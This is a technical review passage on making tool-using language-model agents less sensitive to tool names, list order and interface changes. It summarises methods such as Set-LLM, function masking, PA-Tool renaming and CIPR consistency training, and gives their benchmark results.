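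Lexinvariant models were also about four times as accurate as ordinary ones on artificial reasoning tasks with arbitrary symbols, but Huang and colleagues call the property "far too strong" for most practical applications. A lexinvariant tool-using agent would have to decipher English before it could read a tool's description. A designer could in principle randomise only the tool names, not the words in the descriptions, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

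### Reading a list of options as a set

Order is easier to remove from a language model, because the model only has to ignore the order of the options, not the order of the words within them. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) modify existing models to do this in four steps. They first remove the position numbers, then the causal mask within the prompt. A model with only these changes cannot use word order at all, so they next number the tokens again, but start every option at the same position. Finally, they block attention between tokens in different options.

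The fourth step blocks the exchange of information between options, so that the model can tell which words belong together. Suppose one tool "returns current conditions" and another "returns future conditions", with "current" and "future" at the same position. Without the block, swapping these two words would leave the model with the same words at the same positions, so it couldn't tell which tool gives forecasts. The block lets "future" exchange information only with its own option and the shared text.

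Reordering the options provably has no effect on the model's answer. Each token keeps its position number and can attend to the same tokens as before. Attention adds up their contributions regardless of order, so every token has the same internal representation and only its place in memory differs. The answer comes from outside the list, so it stays the same too. An agent needs this invariance when its tools move but keep their names.

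Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models. "Worst order" counts a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order of the options tested.

| Model and test | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, worst order | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
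| Gemma 2B, ARC-Challenge | 56.3 | 26.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 2B, CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 77.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SIQA | 80.8 | 73.9 | 81.5 |

Across five models and four tests, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases. It also beat a majority vote over all orders in 16 of 20, even though that vote takes 24 runs for a question with four options. The guarantee therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all on these tests. But it depended on numerical precision, because computers round sums slightly differently when the terms change order. Egressy and Stühmer used 32-bit numbers for every evaluation and saw no inconsistencies.

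They tested only multiple-choice questions, trained separately for each test, and removed numbering from the options because numbers would have brought the order back. Lists of tools could cause other difficulties. For example, the description "use this after `search`" refers to another tool, and the fourth step prevents the two from exchanging information directly.

A theoretical result helps explain why Egressy and Stühmer changed the mask. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer that consists only of attention layers with a causal mask, and prove that it can't restore a shuffled list to its original order, even when the input states how the list was shuffled. Restoring the order means moving at least one item to an earlier place, and the mask stops information from moving to earlier positions.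 The task becomes possible without the mask, or with blank tokens after the list as working space. A language model that writes out its reasoning has such space, so the result doesn't rule out ordinary models learning to ignore order.

### Narrow Decision Models

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme to typed decision models such as Jev. The paper's model is meant for a single organisation, and its main example is a legal office that must send each court communication to the right unit.

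The model arranges a request as a tree, with the document at the root, each question as a branch, and each option as a branch of its question. A token can attend only to its own block and the blocks above it, so the tokens in an option can attend to its question and the document, but not to other options or other questions. Position numbers continue from the end of the block above, so all the options for a question start at the same number.

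An option's internal representation depends only on its own words, the blocks above it and these position numbers, none of which change when the list is reordered. A small network with no position information, of the kind studied in *Deep Sets*, then compares the options and scores them. Reordering the options therefore reorders their scores in the same way, so the model is equivariant. Antunes and colleagues point out that shared position numbers would be enough for equivariance. The mask also guarantees that the answer to one question doesn't depend on the other questions in the request.

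The researchers confirmed both properties on a trained model. Shuffling the options of 905 questions changed none of its answers, and no probability moved by more than 0.000002. A small ordinary language model, Qwen3-0.6B, changed its answer on 41% of the same questions, though its accuracy stayed between 28% and 29%. As with Jev, reordering affected which questions the model answered correctly more than it affected how many.

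Insensitivity to order doesn't make a model accurate. On questions about users' requests in Portuguese, accuracy fell from 95.6% with four options to 74.0% with 60. When the model had to find the right unit in fictitious organisations it had never seen, it succeeded in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.2% for matching words in the unit descriptions and 6.7% for always taking the first option.

### Names remain in the input

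Neither design makes a model ignore names. If a developer swaps the names `get_weather` and `get_forecast` but leaves the descriptions where they are, the text of both options changes. The proofs cover only reordering, so they place no limit on how the answer may change. Antunes and colleagues try to weaken the dependence on names through training. They replace 30% of the option names in their synthetic data with meaningless codes, so that only the descriptions identify those options. But in validation they shuffle the order of the options and not the names, so their results don't show how well this works.

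A model can be fully insensitive to names if it never receives them, as Azizi and colleagues showed with VON, or if it receives random vectors instead, as in Headless-AD. Both approaches discard whatever the names conveyed. VON can still read descriptions, but Headless-AD has none, so it can't make an informed first guess about any action. It therefore loses the benefit that an accurate label provided in the ten-button example.

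Order-invariance doesn't solve the duplicate problem either, because a Narrow Decision Model still applies softmax to its scores. The network that compares options could learn to correct for copies, but the design doesn't require it to.

### What a model can learn from arbitrary symbols

Even with plenty of evidence, a model may fail to discover some patterns if the symbols change meaning in every episode. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained small transformers to predict how a hidden rule maps 16 symbols to one another. Half the time the rule was arbitrary, and half the time it had a structure that the model could detect and use. In one experiment, the structured rules shifted every symbol by the same number of places around a circle. In another, they swapped symbols in pairs, so that if A led to B, B led to A. The table shows how far the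 model's uncertainty was from an ideal reasoner's, where zero is a perfect match.

| Structured rule | Symbols | Error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | The numbers 0 to 15 | 0.12 |
| Shift | Arbitrary, with fixed meanings | 0.009 |
| Shift | Arbitrary, reassigned every episode | 1.28 |
| Couples | Arbitrary, reassigned every episode | 0.009 |

A model can recognise couples from repetition alone, whatever the symbols are called, but to recognise a shift it has to know the symbols' order around the circle. The model was given this order at the start of each episode but didn't learn to use it. A model 112 times larger still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a mid-sized one for more than three times as long didn't help either.

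The models had difficulty combining translation with addition. A model trained only to translate symbols into numbers, using the stated order, was right every time. When the task was to translate a symbol, add a constant and translate back, accuracy reached 18.6%, against 6.25% for guessing. An ideal reasoner would do equally well under any labels, so the shortfall comes from what these networks learned rather than from the evidence they were given. The models also had to answer immediately, and one that could write down the translation first might do better.

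Arbitrary names did no harm in these experiments as long as each name kept its meaning. The failure came from reassigning the names in every episode, which is also how Headless-AD and lexinvariant models avoid depending on names. An agent trained this way could probably learn that two unnamed buttons undo each other, but might never learn that sixteen of them are consecutive settings of a dial.

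## Can training or a renaming layer remove the dependence on names?

Training on varied names and tool lists makes an agent less dependent on names, but familiar names can still mislead it. A renaming layer removes the dependence by replacing every tool name with a neutral one before the model reads it. But neutral names often lower accuracy on ordinary tasks, especially if the model hasn't been trained to use them.

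### Random names in training

The simplest remedy is function masking. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Hammer* to fine-tune small models that can run on a phone. In each training example, a program replaces the names of tools and arguments with random strings, both in the tool list and in the correct answer. As with the random vectors in Headless-AD, the model gains nothing by memorising the strings, but here it can still read descriptions of what each tool and argument does.

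Lin and colleagues tested models on Seal-Tools, a tool-use benchmark, with all names replaced by random strings. A model fine-tuned without masking lost much of its accuracy, while the Hammer model lost far less.

Masking doesn't seem to make models worse with ordinary names. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two DeepSeek models with masking and compared them with another developer's models, which had the same starting point and trained on most of the same data. With ordinary names, the masked models averaged 74.9 and 70.9 out of 100 over five tests, while the other developer's models averaged 67.7 and 66.8. But the masked models also trained on 7,500 extra examples in which no tool was suitable, so masking may not explain the whole gain. *ToolPRM* (2025) isolates the effect of masking for a model that guides another model's tool calls. Masking part of the guiding model's training data raised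 the average score on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) only from 84.9 to 85.6.

When Lin and colleagues masked a larger share of the Seal-Tools training data, a small model learned Seal-Tools more slowly but did better on a different benchmark. A developer whose tools will never change may therefore want less masking than one who expects new tools.

Masking hides only the names. As Tajdini and colleagues note, a model can still rely on a tool's position or on which other tools are in the list.

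### Varying the whole interface

Engineers often train robots in simulations that randomly vary conditions such as friction and lighting, hoping the robots will then handle the real world as one more variation. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to tools in *AgentRobustBench*. They made 22 kinds of change to 199 tool-use tasks and tested 21 models. (An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, calls the benchmark RobustBench-TC.)

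| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or descriptions | Typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing between similar tools | A costlier tool whose name suggests that it is cheap | About 40 points |
| Result of the first call | A time-out | About 30 points |

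Names cause most of the errors models make when choosing between similar tools. Models choose a tool whose name suggests efficiency even when its description states a higher cost, and they do worst when the right tool has an abbreviated name. Some of these tests may be too strict. In one published example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the benchmark accepts `cou_info.cap` but not `country_info.capital`, even though the request doesn't mention cost and both tools would presumably give the right answer.

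To reduce these losses, Zhou and colleagues modified ToolRL, a public recipe that uses reinforcement learning to teach models to call tools. Their version, ToolRL-DR, replaces the training examples with copies that contain changes from the first three rows of the table. The results below are for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training examples | Accuracy on original tasks | With similar tools | After a failed first call |
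|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Half changed | 65.8% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| All changed | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Varied training raised accuracy on tasks with similar tools by up to 12 points, but the model still failed more than two-thirds of them. The training had no clear effect on the original tasks. The trained model handled failed calls better, although its training didn't include them, mainly because it was less likely to stop without retrying.

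Developers can't foresee every change, so it matters how much this training helps with changes it doesn't include. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues left out the examples with similar tools and then tested the model on such tools. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included them. Just over a third of the gain carried over to a kind of change the model hadn't been trained on.

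Lv and colleagues tried a similar remedy for models trained on recorded runs, altering 30% of the runs. In some, they reworded the tools' names and documentation. In others, they inserted an unexpected result, such as a message naming a replacement tool, followed by the right response to it. In a third group, they inserted an error that made the task impossible, after which the agent declined to answer.

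In one test, a useless tool took over a familiar name. Training on the altered runs cut the resulting loss of accuracy from 50.4% to 4.1%, while rewording alone cut it to 14.9%. When an error message named a replacement tool, the loss fell from 45.3% to 5.3%. Fine-tuned agents can therefore learn to act on a correction, at least when their training includes very similar corrections.

### Giving the model the names it expects

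Lee and colleagues take the opposite approach. Instead of training a model to cope with any name, their method, PA-Tool, gives each tool a name that the model would be likely to choose for it:

1. The model reads the tool's description and suggests 32 names.
2. A program counts how many of the other suggestions are similar to each one. Two names are similar if the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other is at most 20% of the length of the longest suggestion.
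3. The name with the most similar suggestions becomes the tool's new name.

Suppose the model suggests `get_weather_forecast`, `get_weather_forecasts`, `weather_forecast` and `fetch_forecast`. The longest has 21 characters, so two names count as similar if they are at most 4.2 edits apart. The first name is one edit from the second and four from the third, so it has two similar names. The second and third have one each and the fourth has none, so the tool is renamed `get_weather_forecast`.

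PA-Tool helped four small models select the right tool more often on RoTBench. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 58.1% to 68.6%, and the other three gained 5.7 to 6.7 points. Gains on complete tasks were smaller. On a retail customer-service benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to familiarity. They theorize that a model's suggestions cluster around names it often saw in training. But the new names may simply be clearer. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four MetaTool benchmark tasks, including its accuracy with names that two people chose to be more intuitive.

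| Task | Original names | Names chosen by people | PA-Tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish similar tools | 61.5% | 69.3% | 70.4% |
| Suit a particular user | 73.9% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| Notice that no tool fits | 53.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Select several tools | 78.7% | 86.5% | 88.3% |

The names people chose produced at least 80% of the gain on every task. Names generated by a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised Llama's accuracy at distinguishing similar tools by 8.1 points, nearly as much as the names Llama generated itself. Many of the original names were obscure. For example, a tool called `Figlet`, which turns text into decorative lettering, became `ascii_converter`.

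Renaming also helped less after fine-tuning. PA-Tool's gain on RoTBench shrank from 10.5 points to 4.7 after Llama trained on about 2,500 examples from MetaTool, and to 2.8 after it trained on twice as many.

### Comparing choices under two interfaces

Training on varied interfaces scores the agent's answer under each interface separately. It does not directly require the agent to make the same choice under two equivalent interfaces, so the agent can learn a different shortcut for each kind of change. Tajdini and colleagues add this requirement in a method called Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR).

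For each training example, a program gives the tools neutral names such as `function_01`. It then makes a second list that adds a degraded copy of every tool, gives all the tools new neutral names, and puts them in random order. Because the program made both lists, it can match each tool across them and compare how likely the agent is to choose it in each.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

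D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

q(a) is the probability of choosing a under the first list, and p(a) is the probability under the changed list. Suppose that, under the first list, the weather agent calls the forecast tool with probability 0.8, calls the current-weather tool with probability 0.1, and makes no call with probability 0.1. The table shows the divergence for three possible responses to the changed list.

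| Response to the changed list | Forecast tool | Current-weather tool | No call | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Less certain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.46 |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.32.

A degraded twin doesn't appear in the first list, so its q is zero and the divergence would be infinite. Tajdini and colleagues replace the zero with 10⁻¹². If the agent moves a probability of 0.1 from the forecast tool to its twin, the divergence is about 2.4, which is larger than the divergence from confusing the two original tools.

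The full training loss is

L = L_task + λ₁ KL_rescore + λ₂ KL_rollout.

L_task is the ordinary loss for solving the task, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two comparisons. KL_rescore compares the agent's probabilities at each decision in one response with those in a copy where only the tool names differ. It leaves out the twins and needs no new text from the model. For KL_rollout, the agent writes several new responses under each list, twins included, and the term compares the average probabilities. The agent's reasoning can then differ between the lists, as it should when there are new tools to consider.

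Both comparisons reward choices that agree, whether or not they are correct. An agent that chose among the original tools at random and ignored the twins would incur no penalty, so only L_task trains it to choose the right tool. Training also moves only the choice under the changed list, towards the choice under the first list. If the first choice is wrong, the penalty reinforces the mistake.

### How much the comparison adds

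Tajdini and colleagues trained two models with the ToolRL recipe and tested them on 2,501 BFCL tasks, with changes that weren't part of the training. Some changes added typing errors or distracting tools. Others added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool under a new name, so that the familiar name belonged to the worse choice. The request either stated no preference or asked for the cheaper or faster tool. The table gives accuracy on the original tasks, then average accuracy under the changes.

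| Training | Names in the test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 73.3% / 40.6% | 84.8% / 76.4% |
| Standard | Neutral | 70.7% / 49.5% | 84.6% / 73.4% |
| Varied interfaces | Neutral | 74.0% / 54.2% | 84.8% / 79.7% |
| Varied interfaces and comparison | Neutral | 74.9% / 56.1% | 85.0% / 80.7% |

With neutral names, training on varied interfaces raised accuracy under the changes by 4.7 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one. The comparison added only 1.9 and 1.0 points. Its clearest gains were 2.1 to 2.7 points on some of the tests with cheaper or faster tools. Even these gains are uncertain, because the researchers trained each version only once and another run might give a different result.

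On RoTBench, the comparison did not help the smaller model and appears to have harmed the larger one. With neutral names and noise in the tool lists, the smaller model scored 36.3% with or without it, while the larger model's score fell from 49.0% to 39.7% with it. These scores also require correct arguments, so they aren't comparable with PA-Tool's.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Tajdini and colleagues trained the smaller model with lists changed in different ways. They then tested it on requests for the cheaper or faster tool, with either the better or the worse tool listed first.

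| Training | Better tool first | Worse tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 32.4% |
| One similar tool added, with comparison | 70.8% | 16.5% |
| New order only, with comparison | 36.3% | 59.9% |
| Twins and new order, without comparison | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Twins and new order, with comparison | 60.5% | 46.9% |

After training with one added tool, the model relied heavily on position. Combining twins with a random order gave the highest average accuracy, but accuracy still differed by 10 to 14 points between the two orders. In this test, the comparison rarely helped unless the better tool came first. Training on shuffled lists therefore reduced the dependence on order but did not remove it, whereas a network like Set-LLM removes it by design.

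The comparison can also make an agent less willing to act, because repeatedly choosing "no call" counts as consistent. When the request stated no preference, the larger model trained with CIPR called the worse tool about 25 percentage points less often than the one with standard training. But it also declined to call any tool in 388 more cases out of 30,012. In one of these, it correctly recommended the cheaper tool and asked the user whether to go ahead, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

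Standard training did better on longer tasks, where an agent helps a simulated airline or shop customer. The table gives the larger model's average reward out of 100, first with the original tools and then averaged over the three groups of changes.

| Training | Names | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | Original | 76.0 / 71.2 | 65.3 / 59.2 |
| Standard | Original | 76.0 / 73.4 | 66.7 / 64.0 |
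| Varied interfaces | Neutral | 74.0 / 69.2 | 58.1 / 56.9 |
| Varied interfaces and comparison | Neutral | 68.0 / 71.9 | 57.3 / 56.3 |

CIPR had the smallest gap between original and changed tools, as Tajdini and colleagues emphasise, but partly because it did worse with the original tools. Standard training scored higher than CIPR in every column. The airline differences could be chance, since the margins of error are 12 to 14 points. For the shop, both models with neutral names did worse than the released model. The results don't include standard training with neutral names, so we can't tell whether the names or the training lowered the scores.

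### Why the renaming layer is still needed

Tajdini and colleagues also used CIPR to repair AgentLM-7B, whose WebShop reward had fallen from 78.9 to 5.5 when synonyms replaced the action names. They trained a copy of the model to make the same choices under neutral names as the original made under the usual names, and added KL_rescore. The repaired model scored 76.0 with the synonyms. But both the original and the repaired model scored zero when the researchers swapped the two action names, so that `search` clicked and `click` searched.

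Tajdini and colleagues therefore keep a renaming layer in the finished agent. It replaces the names of tools and arguments with neutral ones throughout the model's input, including earlier turns of the conversation. When the model calls `function_02`, the layer replaces that name with the tool's real one. As with VON, renaming the tools then doesn't change the model's input, as long as their order and descriptions stay the same. The repaired WebShop agent scored 81.0 with this layer.

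In the BFCL test where the request asked for the cheaper or faster tool, the renaming layer made much more difference than the training. With the better tool listed first and the original names shown, the smaller model scored 29.6% after standard training and 28.7% after CIPR. When the layer substituted neutral names, it scored 59.7% and 60.5%. CIPR therefore did not make the smaller model rely less on familiar names when they were visible.

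The layer does not remove the dependence on order. It numbers the tools by their place in the list, so moving a tool also changes its neutral name. It could assign the numbers at random for each task, but the order of the list would still be part of the model's input. The layer cannot protect an agent from a false description either. It also has to update any description that mentions another tool by name, because that name no longer appears in the list.

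Neutral names can also lower accuracy, as they did on the original BFCL tasks after standard training. The released models had a similar drop of about two points. Training with neutral names doesn't always prevent the loss. On RoTBench without noise, a CIPR model with 9 billion parameters scored 57.1% with the original names and 46.7% with neutral ones, probably because the original names conveyed information that the descriptions left out.

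Some of the larger model's fall from 76.4% to 73.4% under the BFCL changes may be due to the order in which the tools were listed. In the tests with cheaper or faster tools, the researchers always listed the better tool first when they used the original names, but averaged over both orders when they used neutral ones.

### Neutral names or expected names?

Lee and colleagues recommend names that the model is likely to generate, whereas Tajdini and colleagues recommend meaningless names, but both methods work as renaming layers. PA-Tool, the method from Lee and colleagues, generates each name from the tool's description, so a misleading original name never reaches the model.

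Tool names that the model expects suit a small model that its developer can't retrain, especially if it tends to misspell or invent names. On RoTBench, Llama 3.1 8B selected the right tool more than twice as often with PA-Tool's names as with reversed or random strings. The advantage over neutral names like `function_01` is probably smaller, since they are easier to copy than random strings, but neither paper compares them directly with PA-Tool's names.

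Neutral names are more useful when several tools do almost the same job but differ in cost or reliability. PA-Tool would tend to give such tools nearly identical names, which don't help the model choose between them. With neutral names, the model has to use the descriptions to tell the tools apart, so the descriptions must be complete and the model should have been trained with neutral names.

A developer with accurate names and a capable model may not need either kind of remedy. With standard training and the original names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.8% when the request asked for the cheaper or faster tool, the same as on the original tasks, even though the worse tool had the familiar name. It scored only 60.2% when the request stated no preference. Telling an agent what to look for in a tool may therefore be an easier remedy than renaming, although this test always listed the better tool first.
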